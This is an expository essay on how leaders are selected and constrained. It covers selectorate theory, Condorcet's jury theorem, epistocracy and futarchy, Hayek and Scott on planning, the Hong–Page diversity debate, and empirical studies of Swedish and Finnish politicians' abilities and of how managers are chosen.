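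The leader has a fixed budget to spend on public and private goods. Public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, benefit everybody. Private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, go only to the leader's supporters. The leader keeps whatever is unspent. A challenger then offers a different package, and the leader falls if too many supporters defect.

Suppose a leader has a budget of $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would give every person in the country something worth $20. A leader who needs 10 supporters can pay them $100 each, and they will prefer the money. A leader who needs 100 supporters can pay them only $10 each, so they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to them. A kind leader who needed only 10 supporters but spent the money on everyone could lose power to a rival who offered those 10 people $100 each. In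 this theory, then, a leader's character matters much less than the number of supporters the leader needs.

Real policies usually mix the two kinds of goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates on African governments that bought farmers' crops below the world price and then handed out cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but the governments could reserve the subsidies for farmers who supported them.

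A larger selectorate makes a leader's supporters more loyal. A challenger who wins may replace the people who helped, and a defector's chance of a place in the new coalition is *W*/*S*, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the coalition has 10 members and the selectorate 20, that chance is one in two. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, it is one in a hundred. Supporters who are likely to lose their place will stay for a smaller reward, and the leader can keep the difference. A one-party state with a large party membership and a tiny inner circle is therefore close to ideal for its ruler.

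Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2026), in *Political Life Cycles*, added a leader's time in office to the theory. New leaders don't yet know which supporters they can trust, so supporters fear replacement and demand more. Two of Fidel Castro's 21 original ministers had left by the end of 1959, and four more left in 1960. Those who survive such a reshuffle can expect to keep their places, so they demand less for their loyalty. The theory predicts that the longer leaders rule, the fewer public goods they will provide, and that private favours will make up a larger share of what they provide. The data fit both predictions, although the effect of time is small compared with that of coalition size. A ruler's conduct can therefore get worse over the years, as Acton would expect, without any change in the ruler's character.

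The theory treats supporters as interchangeable, so it cannot explain why policy might change when generals replace trade unionists in a coalition of the same size. It also assumes that leaders need human supporters, but advanced AI may reduce that need.

### Who enforces the limits

Judges, legislators and soldiers have to enforce limits on office, and somebody has to select those people. Madison saw part of this problem. He made an exception for judges to his rule about separate appointments, because they need special qualifications and should be chosen by whichever method best secures those qualifications. The same problem arises in selectorate theory. Rulers do best with a small coalition and a large selectorate, so they have a reason to change the rules in that direction, and people who could stop them may instead accept a place in the smaller coalition.

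Madison's main answer was that the enforcers need only ambition, since each would defend the powers of their own office. That answer is weaker when the same party controls several branches. A legislator whose career depends on the president's party may gain more by giving way than by resisting. Hume had already observed that people will go to greater lengths for a party than for themselves. His example also relies partly on good character. The House of Commons was strong enough to take over the whole British government, and he thought it held back because the Crown could win over many members with jobs and honours. But the Crown also needed the help of the "honest and disinterested part of the house".

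Brennan and Hamlin's chapter *Economising on virtue* (2000) offers a way to combine the two views. To economise on virtue is to design institutions in which self-interest, as well as virtue, pushes people towards good results. Brennan and Hamlin trace the idea back to St Augustine, who defended private property as a guard against sin. A later chapter, *Mechanisms and dispositional choice*, distinguishes economising on virtue in use, which means getting by with less of it, from economising in its allocation, which means putting the available virtue where it matters most. Their example of the latter is a supreme court whose members are chosen for their respect for the constitution and keep the legislature within constitutional rules.

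A small calculation shows what good placement could achieve. Suppose that one person in ten would uphold the constitution against their own interest. A court of nine people drawn at random would have less than one chance in a thousand of containing a majority of them. If careful screening raised each judge's chance of being such a person to 60%, the court would have a trustworthy majority about 73% of the time. Screening nine people that carefully is easier than screening thousands of officials. Still, the court would lack a trustworthy majority about one time in four, and the screeners could abuse their position.

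Brennan and Hamlin do not think virtuous people can safely have unlimited power, because good habits may fade when nothing rewards them. They therefore keep Madison's divided powers and regular elections. Their earlier article, *Economizing on virtue* (1995), examines the worry that such institutions may undermine virtue. For example, if an office checks every expense claim, honest staff cannot show that they would have been honest without the checks, and they may stop taking pride in their honesty.

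### Where the disagreement is factual

Pessimists about selection often support limits on office. Meadowcroft ends his account of the auction argument with Hume's maxim about knaves, and Hayek wanted a system in which bad people could do the least harm. Proof that the worst usually rise would therefore count against Besley and *Federalist 57* but strengthen the case for *Federalist 51*. Hume never took his maxim to be literally true of everyone, so proof that some politicians are decent would not refute him.

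People who reach high positions may be less able or more able than those who do not. Caselli and Morelli's model suggests they can be less able, but parties observe candidates for a long time, which should help them choose more able ones. Whether people who reach high positions are less honest or more callous is a separate factual question.

People who emphasize selection and people who emphasize limits on office disagree about what happens when a country changes its leader but keeps its rules. Selectorate theory implies that policy should change little, while Althaus and Baumann's account of malevolent rulers implies that it could change enormously. If Acton was right that power corrupts, even a well-chosen leader will get worse the longer they stay in office, and the benefits of good selection will fade.

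## The dispute over intelligence and deliberate design

Well-chosen leaders who stay honest can still decide badly. Optimists think that more knowledge, abler people and better procedures would prevent many bad decisions. Sceptics reply that cleverness can make mistakes larger, and that markets and customs draw on knowledge no planner has. Some people don't fit neatly on either side, such as the economist Robin Hanson, who distrusts official experts as much as any sceptic does but wants a carefully designed betting system to take over much of their role.

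### Condorcet's theorem and votes for the knowledgeable

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave the optimists one of their oldest arguments. Suppose eleven people vote on a question with one right answer and one wrong one, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The majority will then be right about 75% of the time. If each person is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 92% of the time.

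Larger groups do better still. With 101 members who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and this approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A few tosses may mislead, but over many, the true side will almost certainly come up more often.

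The theorem assumes that everyone is equally competent. If some people know more, adding voters can make decisions worse. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. If eight people who are right 60% of the time join them, with one vote each, the figure falls to 86%. Giving each expert three votes raises it to 91%, slightly better than the experts manage alone, because the other eight can still overrule two mistaken experts.

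Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University (not the Geoffrey Brennan of the auction argument), proposes something similar for elections: an epistocracy, in which citizens who know more about politics have more voting power. Writing in the Los Angeles Times (2016), he blames voters' ignorance on their incentives. Many people would study if a philanthropist offered them $10 million for passing an introductory economics course, but few would for a one in 100 million chance at the prize, which is worth ten cents on average. A single vote is about as unlikely to decide an election, so voters have little reason to study policy. Politicians who court the typical voter then adopt that voter's mistakes.

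An epistocracy could give extra votes to people who pass the citizenship exam. It could also choose 10,000 citizens by lottery and let only them vote, after some training. Brennan's "simulated oracle" would let everyone vote and state their views on policy, but would also test their knowledge and record details such as age and income. Statisticians would then estimate what the same population would want if it were better informed. Suppose 60% of retired women in small towns oppose a trade deal, but only 35% of those who pass the test do. The statisticians would keep that group's full weight in the election but count it as 35% opposed. This works only if knowledge explains the gap. If the women who passed were also richer, and the statisticians hadn't adjusted for income, they would mistake rich people's preferences for informed ones.

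Brennan would keep courts, a bill of rights and widely shared power. To stop parties from rigging the voter test, he suggests letting voters choose it, since people who cannot judge trade policy may still know what a good voter should know. He compares restrictions on voting to plumbers' licences.

The philosopher David Estlund objects that knowing more than other people does not entitle anyone to rule them. He calls the contrary belief the "expert/boss fallacy" (Econlib, 2011). Brennan agrees that expertise alone gives nobody a right to rule. He argues instead that people should not have to live under incompetent decisions, just as a defendant should not have to accept the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence. Estlund also argues that nobody can identify competent voters beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out would have a fair complaint. *The promise and peril of epistocracy*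 (2019) accepts much of Brennan's criticism of democracy but argues that we probably lack the knowledge to make his alternative work well.

If a poor test gave the triple votes to three of the eight less expert members, the group of eleven would be right only 78% of the time, compared with 86% with equal votes.

### Betting on policy

In *Futarchy*, Hanson agrees that governments ignore people who know better, but he would not put those people in charge, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who know most. He proposes futarchy, a form of government in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a policy would become law when betting markets clearly predicted that it would raise that measure.

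Suppose that speculators trade an asset that will pay $1 for each point on a welfare index ten years from now. Trades in one market count only if the government adopts a certain policy, and trades in another count only if it does not. If the asset costs $62 in the first market and $58 in the second, speculators expect the policy to add four points, so the government adopts it. Anyone who knows that the index would be only 55 under the policy can sell at $62 and expect to gain $7. Such sales push the price towards $55. But if the price falls below $58, the government rejects the policy and cancels the trades in the first market, so the seller earns nothing.

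Futarchy depends on three assumptions: that bad policies come largely from neglected knowledge, that we can tell afterwards how well a country has done, and that betting markets combine information better than the alternatives. For the third, Hanson cites racetrack odds that beat racing experts and markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's forecasts of printer sales. Those bets paid out soon, on results nobody could dispute, whereas the effect of a tax reform on national welfare is much harder to establish, even ten years later.

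People in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways of doing the most good, have made a broader case for reform. 80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* starts with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, before which intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. One reader might take that to mean 65% and another 95%. A numerical probability would have let policymakers weigh the risk and let others check the agencies' record later. 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions* argues that better handling of complex, high-stakes decisions, particularly about global catastrophes, could be among the most valuable things to work on. The organization is much less sure which reforms would help or how hard they would be to achieve.

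### When the theorem works in reverse

Condorcet's arithmetic also supports the sceptics. If eleven people are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 25% of the time, so they would do better to let one member, picked at random, decide. With 101 people, the majority is right about 2% of the time. People can easily do worse than chance on particular questions, for instance when a convincing witness is lying.

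Shared errors make a majority vote less reliable, even when each voter is usually right. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may all have read the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the limit loosely, saying that a very large group can only be as good as the facts available to it. For example, if each member of a committee is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound, but only 30% of the time when it is misleading, and the evidence misleads in one case out of four, then each member is right 60% of the time overall. A committee of 101 such members would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but because they share the same evidence, it is right only about 75% of the time. Adding another thousand members with the same evidence would not help.

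More intelligent members might notice that a report is weak, or they might use it to build a more persuasive case. Experiments on reasoning and bias, discussed later, test which is more common.

### Knowledge that planners cannot collect

Hayek thought that central planning brings the worst people to the top, but he also had an argument against it that applies even to honest and brilliant planners. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) concedes that experts might have the best scientific knowledge, if someone chose them well. But running an economy also takes knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes daily. Much of it is unspoken, because people learn a large part of any job by doing it and could not write it all down. Statistics cannot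 capture it, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. A more intelligent planner would receive the same incomplete statistics.

Prices get around part of the problem. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it or switch to substitutes, though very few of them need to know why. Hayek stressed that people had stumbled on the price system without designing or understanding it.

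Hayek's argument is weaker outside markets. A government has no price to consult when deciding whether to start a war, and markets depend on property and contract law, which legislatures partly design. Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, quotes Hayek on scattered knowledge and then proposes creating prices for political questions that lack them. Someone can therefore accept Hayek's account of knowledge and still favour an ambitious design.

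In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described what happens when officials remake the world to fit their records. His first example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. The state wanted a steady income from timber, but the old forests had trees of mixed species and ages, which made the yield hard to predict. Foresters replaced them with straight rows of trees of the same age and species, often Norway spruce. Officials could then look up the expected yield in a table, and unskilled workers could follow standard instructions.

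The first generation of trees grew very well, and other countries copied the method. But the spruces depended on soil that the old forest had built up, and the foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and mixed species that renewed it. The second generation did much worse, and yields eventually fell by 20 to 30%. Storms and insects also did more damage where all the trees were alike. Peasants lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that had never appeared in the state's accounts. The foresters had measured timber well but nothing else, and the full harm took about a century to show.

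Scott thought the worst disasters happen when planners with great confidence in science also have the power to impose their plans on people too weak to resist. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages, often along main roads. Officials could reach them more easily there, but many farmers now lived far from the land they knew how to farm. Food production fell, partly because of drought, and the country had to import grain. By most accounts, Nyerere wanted to help the people he moved.

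Scott picked his cases because they failed, so they cannot show how often planning fails. Health officials used similar methods to eradicate smallpox. They counted cases, standardised procedures and sometimes compelled people to be vaccinated, and few people think that relying on local custom would have been better.

### The able officials who went into Vietnam

The journalist David Halberstam gave the sceptics their most famous example in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972). John F. Kennedy had filled his administration with brilliant men. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had taught at Harvard Business School and run the Ford Motor Company. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had become a dean at Harvard at 34. Halberstam recounts that Lyndon Johnson, then vice-president, was dazzled by them at an early meeting and described them to Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House,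 who replied that he would feel better if just one of them had ever run for sheriff. The United States increased its military personnel in South Vietnam from about 900 when Kennedy took office to more than 500,000 by 1968, but still lost the war.

Halberstam gives several reasons. After the Communists won in China in 1949, accusations of disloyalty drove many of the State Department's best Asia experts out of their posts, and those who remained learned to be careful. McNamara trusted figures, such as counts of enemy dead, that officers in the field had strong reasons to inflate. Colleagues with numbers won arguments against officials who only sensed that the war was going badly. Presidents of both parties also feared being blamed for "losing" another country to Communism.

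Vietnam does not show that less intelligent officials would have done better. George Ball, a senior State Department official as able as the others, warned Kennedy in 1961 that the American commitment could grow to 300,000 troops within five years. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that presidents often had realistic assessments and escalated anyway, because they were determined not to lose while in office. If so, better forecasts would have done little to change their decisions.

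### Intelligence and bad aims

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that a scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous, and that intelligence can also do great harm without a good will to direct it. A clever tyrant plans better, spots plots sooner and stays in power longer than a dull one. Althaus and Baumann worry about cruel people with self-control for the same reason.

The argument applies to institutions as well as rulers. Suppose that nine governments each do good worth 10 units and the tenth does harm worth 100. A technique that makes all ten 50% more effective adds 45 units of good and 50 of harm, so it does net harm even though nine of the ten governments mean well. Rethink Priorities' *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* therefore separates value-neutral work, such as developing technical decision-making tools, from work that improves institutions' aims or helps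 only institutions whose aims are already good. It finds that the second kind usually has a clearer path to doing good.

However, greater intelligence can sometimes make a bad ruler less harmful. A dull tyrant can blunder into a famine or a war that a clever one would have avoided. Some techniques also help decent governments more than bad ones. Public forecasts whose track record can be checked, for instance, are more useful to voters and journalists than to a ruler who relies on deceiving them. In the example, the technique would also be worth having if the nine governments used their new abilities to restrain the tenth.

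### Diverse groups against able ones

Another possible drawback of choosing people for ability is that the ablest may think alike. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, tested this idea with a computer simulation. They placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver had a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the point one step ahead and moved there if the value was higher, then did the same for four ahead and eleven ahead, and repeated the cycle until none of the steps led to a higher value. In a group, each solver began where the previous one had got stuck, and the search ended when no solver could find a higher value.

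Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Random selection also lowered individual ability only slightly. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3.

Hong and Page added a theorem that a large enough random group of solvers will beat an equally large group of the best solvers from a still larger pool. The theorem assumes that solvers never make an answer worse, that none of them always finds the best answer, that at least one solver can improve any given answer except the best, and that one solver is better on average than all the others.

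*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates this with a small example. Four answers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. One solver can only get from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*. Another can only get from *b* to *c*. The first is better on average, scoring 0.75 against 0.69. But if two copies of the first solver start at *a*, they stop at *b*, whereas the two different solvers together reach *d*.

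The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem is false as stated because it omits a condition it needs, that every answer has a different value. She argued that even the corrected theorem has almost no content, because it requires an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver. With six kinds of solver, a random group of fifty will almost certainly include all six kinds, while the best fifty out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best one. It is unsurprising that the best solver plus five others can beat the best solver alone, and employers don't choose among identical candidates. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups that had the highest possible diversity scores. They did worse than a typical random group, so she attributed the original result to randomness rather than diversity.

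Her critics replied on both points. Daniel Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her discussion of randomness is valuable. Daniel Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the original interpretation and asks for clearer measures of diversity. The simulation's measure was certainly crude. It treated the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, so a group could get a top diversity score even if its members all used the same steps.

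In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reproduced the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes, and random groups of nine beat the nine best solvers on 97.6% of them. They report that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, which counts against Thompson's explanation. But they noticed that the "best" solvers were merely lucky, because the values were random and steps that worked well on one landscape didn't help on the next. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, some solvers did well across landscapes, as real experts do, and groups of these experts typically beat more diverse groups.

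Romaniega goes further, arguing that the theorem's assumptions build in its conclusion and that ability outperforms diversity under more realistic ones. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another reanalysis, concludes that diversity may sometimes outperform ability but that these models cannot reliably show when. The simulations do support the modest advice that someone choosing the tenth member of a committee should ask what that person would notice that the other nine would miss, but they don't justify preferring people who are bad at the job.

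The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used Hong and Page's theorem to defend democracy. But the theorem assumes that everyone recognises a better answer as soon as somebody finds it, and voters who disagree about abortion or taxes do not agree on which answer is better.

### Shared errors, feedback and whose ends count

Optimists tend to treat shared errors as a problem that good procedures can fix. Discussion gives each member of a group access to the others' evidence, but it also makes their opinions more alike, so a chair might ask for written judgements before anyone speaks. A sceptic would answer that this does nothing about mistakes members already held before the meeting. If they all went to the same universities and read the same intelligence reports, their written judgements will agree because of that shared background, whether or not they are correct.

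Poor feedback is a problem for both sides of the dispute. When planners manage a spruce forest or a distant war, their errors show up late or unclearly, which makes any clever plan risky. But customs and markets need feedback too. A custom can improve over generations if people who follow a bad version suffer for it and others notice. Nobody can learn by repeated trial how to avoid a nuclear war, so custom offers little experience on such questions, and deliberate planning may be the only choice. Forecasting contests and actual reforms provide some evidence on how far designed procedures can help where feedback is poor.

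Better evidence about procedures would not settle whose ends they should serve. Condorcet's theorem assumes that one answer is right. Under Hanson's futarchy, elected representatives define welfare and speculators predict which policies would increase it. A government that gained control of the welfare index could redefine welfare to suit itself, and the speculators would then accurately predict which policies would best serve the government's own ends.

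## Are those who rise less able?

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish politicians are more able than the people they represent, and that the gap widens with the importance of the office. Models of who runs for office give several reasons why able people might stay out of politics. Sweden is a good place to check whether they do, because its army tested the abilities of nearly every young man for decades and its authorities kept lists of everyone who ran. The study combined these two sets of records.

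### Swedish politicians and their brothers

The records cover more than 200,000 people who ran for a municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won seats. The test scores cover men born between 1951 and 1980. About 90% of these men went through enlistment, mostly at 18, so neither university nor a political career could have affected their results. Each took a written reasoning test and received a cognitive score from 1 to 9. Better scores led to more rewarding postings, so the men had a reason to try.

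Mayors scored 0.68 SD above the average man, and members of parliament about 0.84 SD above. On the usual IQ scale, those gaps would put the average mayor at about 110 and the average member of parliament at about 113. Ordinary councillors scored nearly half an SD above the average man, and candidates who ran for a council and lost scored about a quarter of an SD above. Councillors outscored the local population in 96% of municipalities, so a few cities do not explain the result.

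Politicians look less impressive when compared with other elites. The table gives average scores in 2011 for men in the same birth cohorts. For the leadership score, an army psychologist interviewed each man and rated his maturity, drive and emotional stability.

| Group | Cognitive score (1–9) | Leadership score (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
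| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Mayors were about as able as the heads of medium-sized companies, who earned about 50% more. Doctors had much higher cognitive scores than either group. Swedish politics therefore does not select the country's cleverest people, but these results contradict the claim that the less able rise.

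Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own brothers to test whether these results arose because rich families gave their children both a good education and a start in politics. The gap in ability between councillors and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between councillors and men in general. Everything that brothers share, including money, connections, upbringing and some of their genes, accounts for only the remaining 30%.

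A powerful family could still pick its cleverest child for politics, and a comparison of brothers would not reveal it. The fathers' incomes give some evidence of whether politicians come from such families. In 1979, the fathers of future councillors were on average at about the 51st percentile of income, almost the same as other people's fathers. The fathers of members of parliament were better off, at the 60th percentile on average, and 24% of them belonged to the highest occupational class, compared with 10% of fathers in general.

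Able Swedes do respond to how politics affects their earnings. Politicians from occupations in which pay rises steeply with age were less able, relative to their colleagues, than politicians from occupations with flatter pay. Municipalities that paid their mayors well by local standards had abler people at the top of the party lists. So the career loss in the economic models is real, but other things outweigh it. One is the wish to serve, since most councillors are paid only for the meetings they attend. Another is how parties rank their candidates. The person at the top of a party's list scored higher on average than those below, and parties seemed to rank more strongly by ability where elections were close.

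The evidence comes from one country, Sweden, which has had a century of stable democracy and free education up to university. The army did not test women. To partly make up for this, Dal Bó and colleagues use an earnings score, which compares people's incomes with those of others of similar age, education and line of work. By that measure, female politicians were at least as strongly selected as male ones. But earning power is a poor substitute for a reasoning test, since the two correlate at only 0.17 among men. The leadership interview was open only to men who had scored 5 or more on the written test, so much of the population has no leadership score. The scores also do not measure honesty.

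### Finnish voters and evidence from elsewhere

In Sweden, parties mostly decide which of their candidates win seats, because the seats go almost entirely to those at the top of their lists. Finnish parties usually list their candidates alphabetically, and each voter has to pick one person. The median municipality has 76 candidates. If voters are as ignorant as Jason Brennan believes, Finland's system should select worse politicians than Sweden's.

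*Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2022) compared Finnish conscripts' test scores with the results of six rounds of municipal elections. Councillors scored about a third of an SD above other men in verbal and arithmetic reasoning, and about a tenth of an SD higher in puzzles with shapes. Members of parliament scored about three quarters of an SD above other men in verbal reasoning and about two thirds of an SD higher in arithmetic. On the army's overall intelligence score, which is the closest match to the Swedish test, selection was very similar in Finland and Sweden.

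Finnish candidates who lost were also more able than the public, scoring about 0.2 SD higher in verbal reasoning. Local parties accept most people who ask to run, according to the published version of the study (2025), so Jokela and colleagues suspect this first gap comes mainly from who volunteers. Voters then widen the gap by favoring more able candidates. Many voters have good information, since about half of those surveyed after the 2017 election personally knew the candidate they had voted for. But personal acquaintance cannot be the whole explanation, because selection was stronger in larger municipalities, where there is also more competition for seats.

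The Finnish army also gave conscripts a personality questionnaire. Councillors scored 0.45 SD above other men on the wish to lead and 0.40 SD above them on dutifulness, which covers attitudes to honesty, such as whether a man would return extra change to a shop. For members of parliament, the gap in dutifulness was about 0.9 SD. These results are encouraging, but the answers were self-reported and the army used them to help choose its officers, so ambitious conscripts had good reason to make themselves look honest.

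When Jokela and colleagues considered all the traits together, dutifulness and the wish to lead were the strongest predictors of who ran, while dutifulness and energy were the strongest predictors of who won. Voters did not seem to reward the wish to lead much in itself.

In *Who Becomes a Member of Congress?*, the political scientist Daniel Thompson and colleagues (2019) traced future members of Congress in the 1940 census. Those who were children in 1940 lived in households with more than twice the average income, so family background mattered far more than in Sweden. But members who were already adults had more education and higher earnings than their siblings, which fits the Swedish pattern.

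Research on poorer democracies mostly relies on education to measure ability, because few of them have test scores for the whole population. *Political Selection and the Quality of Government* (Besley, Rohini Pande and Vijayendra Rao, 2005) found that educated villagers in southern India were more likely to win office on village councils and less likely to exploit it. In Colombia, parties can choose whether voters may reorder their candidate lists, and Jokela and colleagues cite a study that found better-qualified politicians on the lists that voters could reorder.

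Autocracies seem to do worse, at least by the same rough measure. Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do Democracies Select More Educated Leaders?*, compared more than a thousand national leaders since 1848 and found that democracies were around 20% more likely to choose highly educated ones. But an autocracy can reward competence below the top. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, found that good economic results helped provincial leaders win promotion mainly if they already had ties to someone in the top leadership. Their explanation is that such ties make able subordinates loyal, and so safe to promote. That would weaken the trade-off between loyalty and competence in Egorov and Sonin's model, though only for people with such ties.

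### What a degree measures

*What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016), by the political scientists Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu, compared leaders with and without degrees, using data on heads of government around the world, members of the US Congress and Brazilian mayors. Overall, graduates did about as well as other leaders or slightly worse. Countries did not prosper more under graduates, graduates in Congress did not pass more bills, and auditors found no less corruption under mayors with degrees. If education were a good measure of ability, these findings would suggest that abler leaders do not perform better.

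A degree is a weaker sign of ability than people tend to assume. Among Swedish men, years of schooling correlate at 0.51 with the cognitive score and at 0.30 with the leadership score. Schooling also depends on parents' money, on the year and place of birth, and on whether someone liked school. Swedish mayors had only about a year and a half (half an SD) more education than the average Swede, so education alone would have understated their ability.

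Carnes and Lupu's comparison also involves people who had already won. A candidate without a degree who reaches Congress has usually overcome some prejudice, and may have done so by being unusually good at something else. Graduates and non-graduates in office could then perform equally well even if education, or the ability it reflects, does improve performance.

Evidence from Finnish local government gives some support to this reading. Meriläinen (2022), in *Political Selection and Economic Policy*, used close elections, in which chance largely decides who gets the last seat. Councils that by chance gained more competent members, meaning people who earned more than others with similar characteristics, ended up with sounder finances. Gaining more graduates seemed to raise public spending without harming the finances. Earning power is an imperfect measure of ability, but the contrast suggests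 that ability can matter to results even where degrees do not.

### Promotion and the Peter principle

Companies know far more about their own staff than voters know about candidates, but they often use that information badly. In 1969, Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull proposed, half in jest, that organisations promote people who do well until they reach a job they cannot do, then leave them there. In time, every post would be held by someone who is not good at it. This idea is usually called the Peter principle.

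Sales departments are a natural place to look for it, since firms like to promote their best sellers and managing a team takes different skills. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, 1,553 of whom became managers, according to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019). They judged managers by how much their subordinates' sales improved. In a summary for the World Economic Forum (2019), they report that a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among those promoted, workers who had sold twice as much as others saw a 7.5% smaller improvement in their subordinates' sales.

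Among the workers a firm promotes, the better sellers can be worse managers on average even if being good at selling does not make anyone worse at managing. Suppose a firm's workers have selling and managing scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, the two skills are unrelated, and the firm promotes anyone whose scores add up to at least 12. A worker with 10 for selling needs only 2 for managing, while a worker with 4 for selling needs 8. Better sellers can therefore be promoted with lower managing scores, so their average managing score is lower.

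If the firm only wants good managers, it is still making a mistake. The people it promotes average about 7.3 for managing skill, whereas the same number promoted on managing skill alone would average 8.4. But the workforce average is 5, so the firm is still promoting people who are much better than average at managing, just not the best available. Benson, Li and Shue's results similarly suggest that firms give sales too much weight, but they do not establish that the people promoted manage worse than those passed over would have.

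Firms may also knowingly accept worse managers because the hope of promotion motivates sales staff to sell more. Benson, Li and Shue found signs of this. Firms gave past sales less weight when choosing managers if the manager's job carried more responsibility, or if they already gave sales staff strong performance pay.

### Managers who volunteered

Because companies decide who manages whom, it is hard to tell a good manager from one with a good team. To avoid this problem, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned managers to teams in an experiment reported in *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*. A fuller version, *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025), describes 555 people, mostly students, who worked in groups of three at a laboratory in Essex. Each manager led up to four different teams.

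The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and each team's overall score was its lowest score among the three. The manager decided who worked on what and could change this at any time. The manager could see the overall score but had to ask to find out which kind of problem had the lowest score. A manager one SD better than average raised a team's results by 0.22 SD, after allowing for how good everyone was at the problems.

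Before the group work, everyone rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to be the manager, knowing that managers and workers would earn the same on average. In about half of the sessions, the people who most wanted the job got it, and in the rest a lottery decided. Teams led by these volunteers scored 0.13 SD lower than teams led by lottery managers, so a lottery manager's team would beat a volunteer's team about 54 times in 100.

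That difference is small and uncertain. Weidmann and colleagues state plainly in the summary of the 2026 journal version that volunteers perform worse. But if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still turn up about 9 times in 100. The true figure may be higher, because the calculation treats the 728 teams as independent, although managers led several teams each and every team in a session had the same method of appointment. The evidence that volunteers did no better than randomly chosen managers is stronger than the evidence that they did worse.

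Lack of ability does not seem to have held the volunteers back. If anything, people who wanted the job scored slightly higher on the problems and the reasoning tests. They were also more extraverted and more willing to take risks, and men wanted the job more than women did. Weidmann and colleagues suspect overconfidence, because people who wanted to be in charge overrated their own performance more than others did. Among the volunteers who got the job, those who thought they were good with people were worse at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and their teams did worse.

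Among managers chosen by lottery, only two of the traits measured clearly predicted success: fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and skill at a game that involves assigning workers to the tasks where they are most useful. Each correlated with managers' performance at a little over 0.2. Age, sex, work experience and an outgoing personality made no clear difference.

Weidmann and colleagues then gave similar tests to store managers at a large South American grocery chain. Among 94 managers, those who scored one SD higher on the assignment game performed 0.19 SD better at their jobs, judged by their stores' sales. Intelligence scores did not predict sales there. That may be because everyone tested was already a manager, so the least suitable people were missing, or because the laboratory task was more like an intelligence test than running a shop is.

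Real employers may be better at spotting good managers than the volunteers were at judging themselves. Weidmann and colleagues found LinkedIn pages with work histories for 73 of the managers in the experiment. Those who had managed one standard deviation better in the laboratory received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25 promotions a year. The volunteers listed an average of 4.1 management skills on their pages, compared with 2.4 for managers chosen by lottery.

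### How both results can hold

The Swedish and Finnish studies measured politicians' test scores at 18, while the Essex experiment measured how well people managed a team. People who want to lead can be somewhat cleverer than average and still lead no better if they are overconfident. Nobody has yet shown that Swedish mayors run their towns better than randomly chosen Swedes would.

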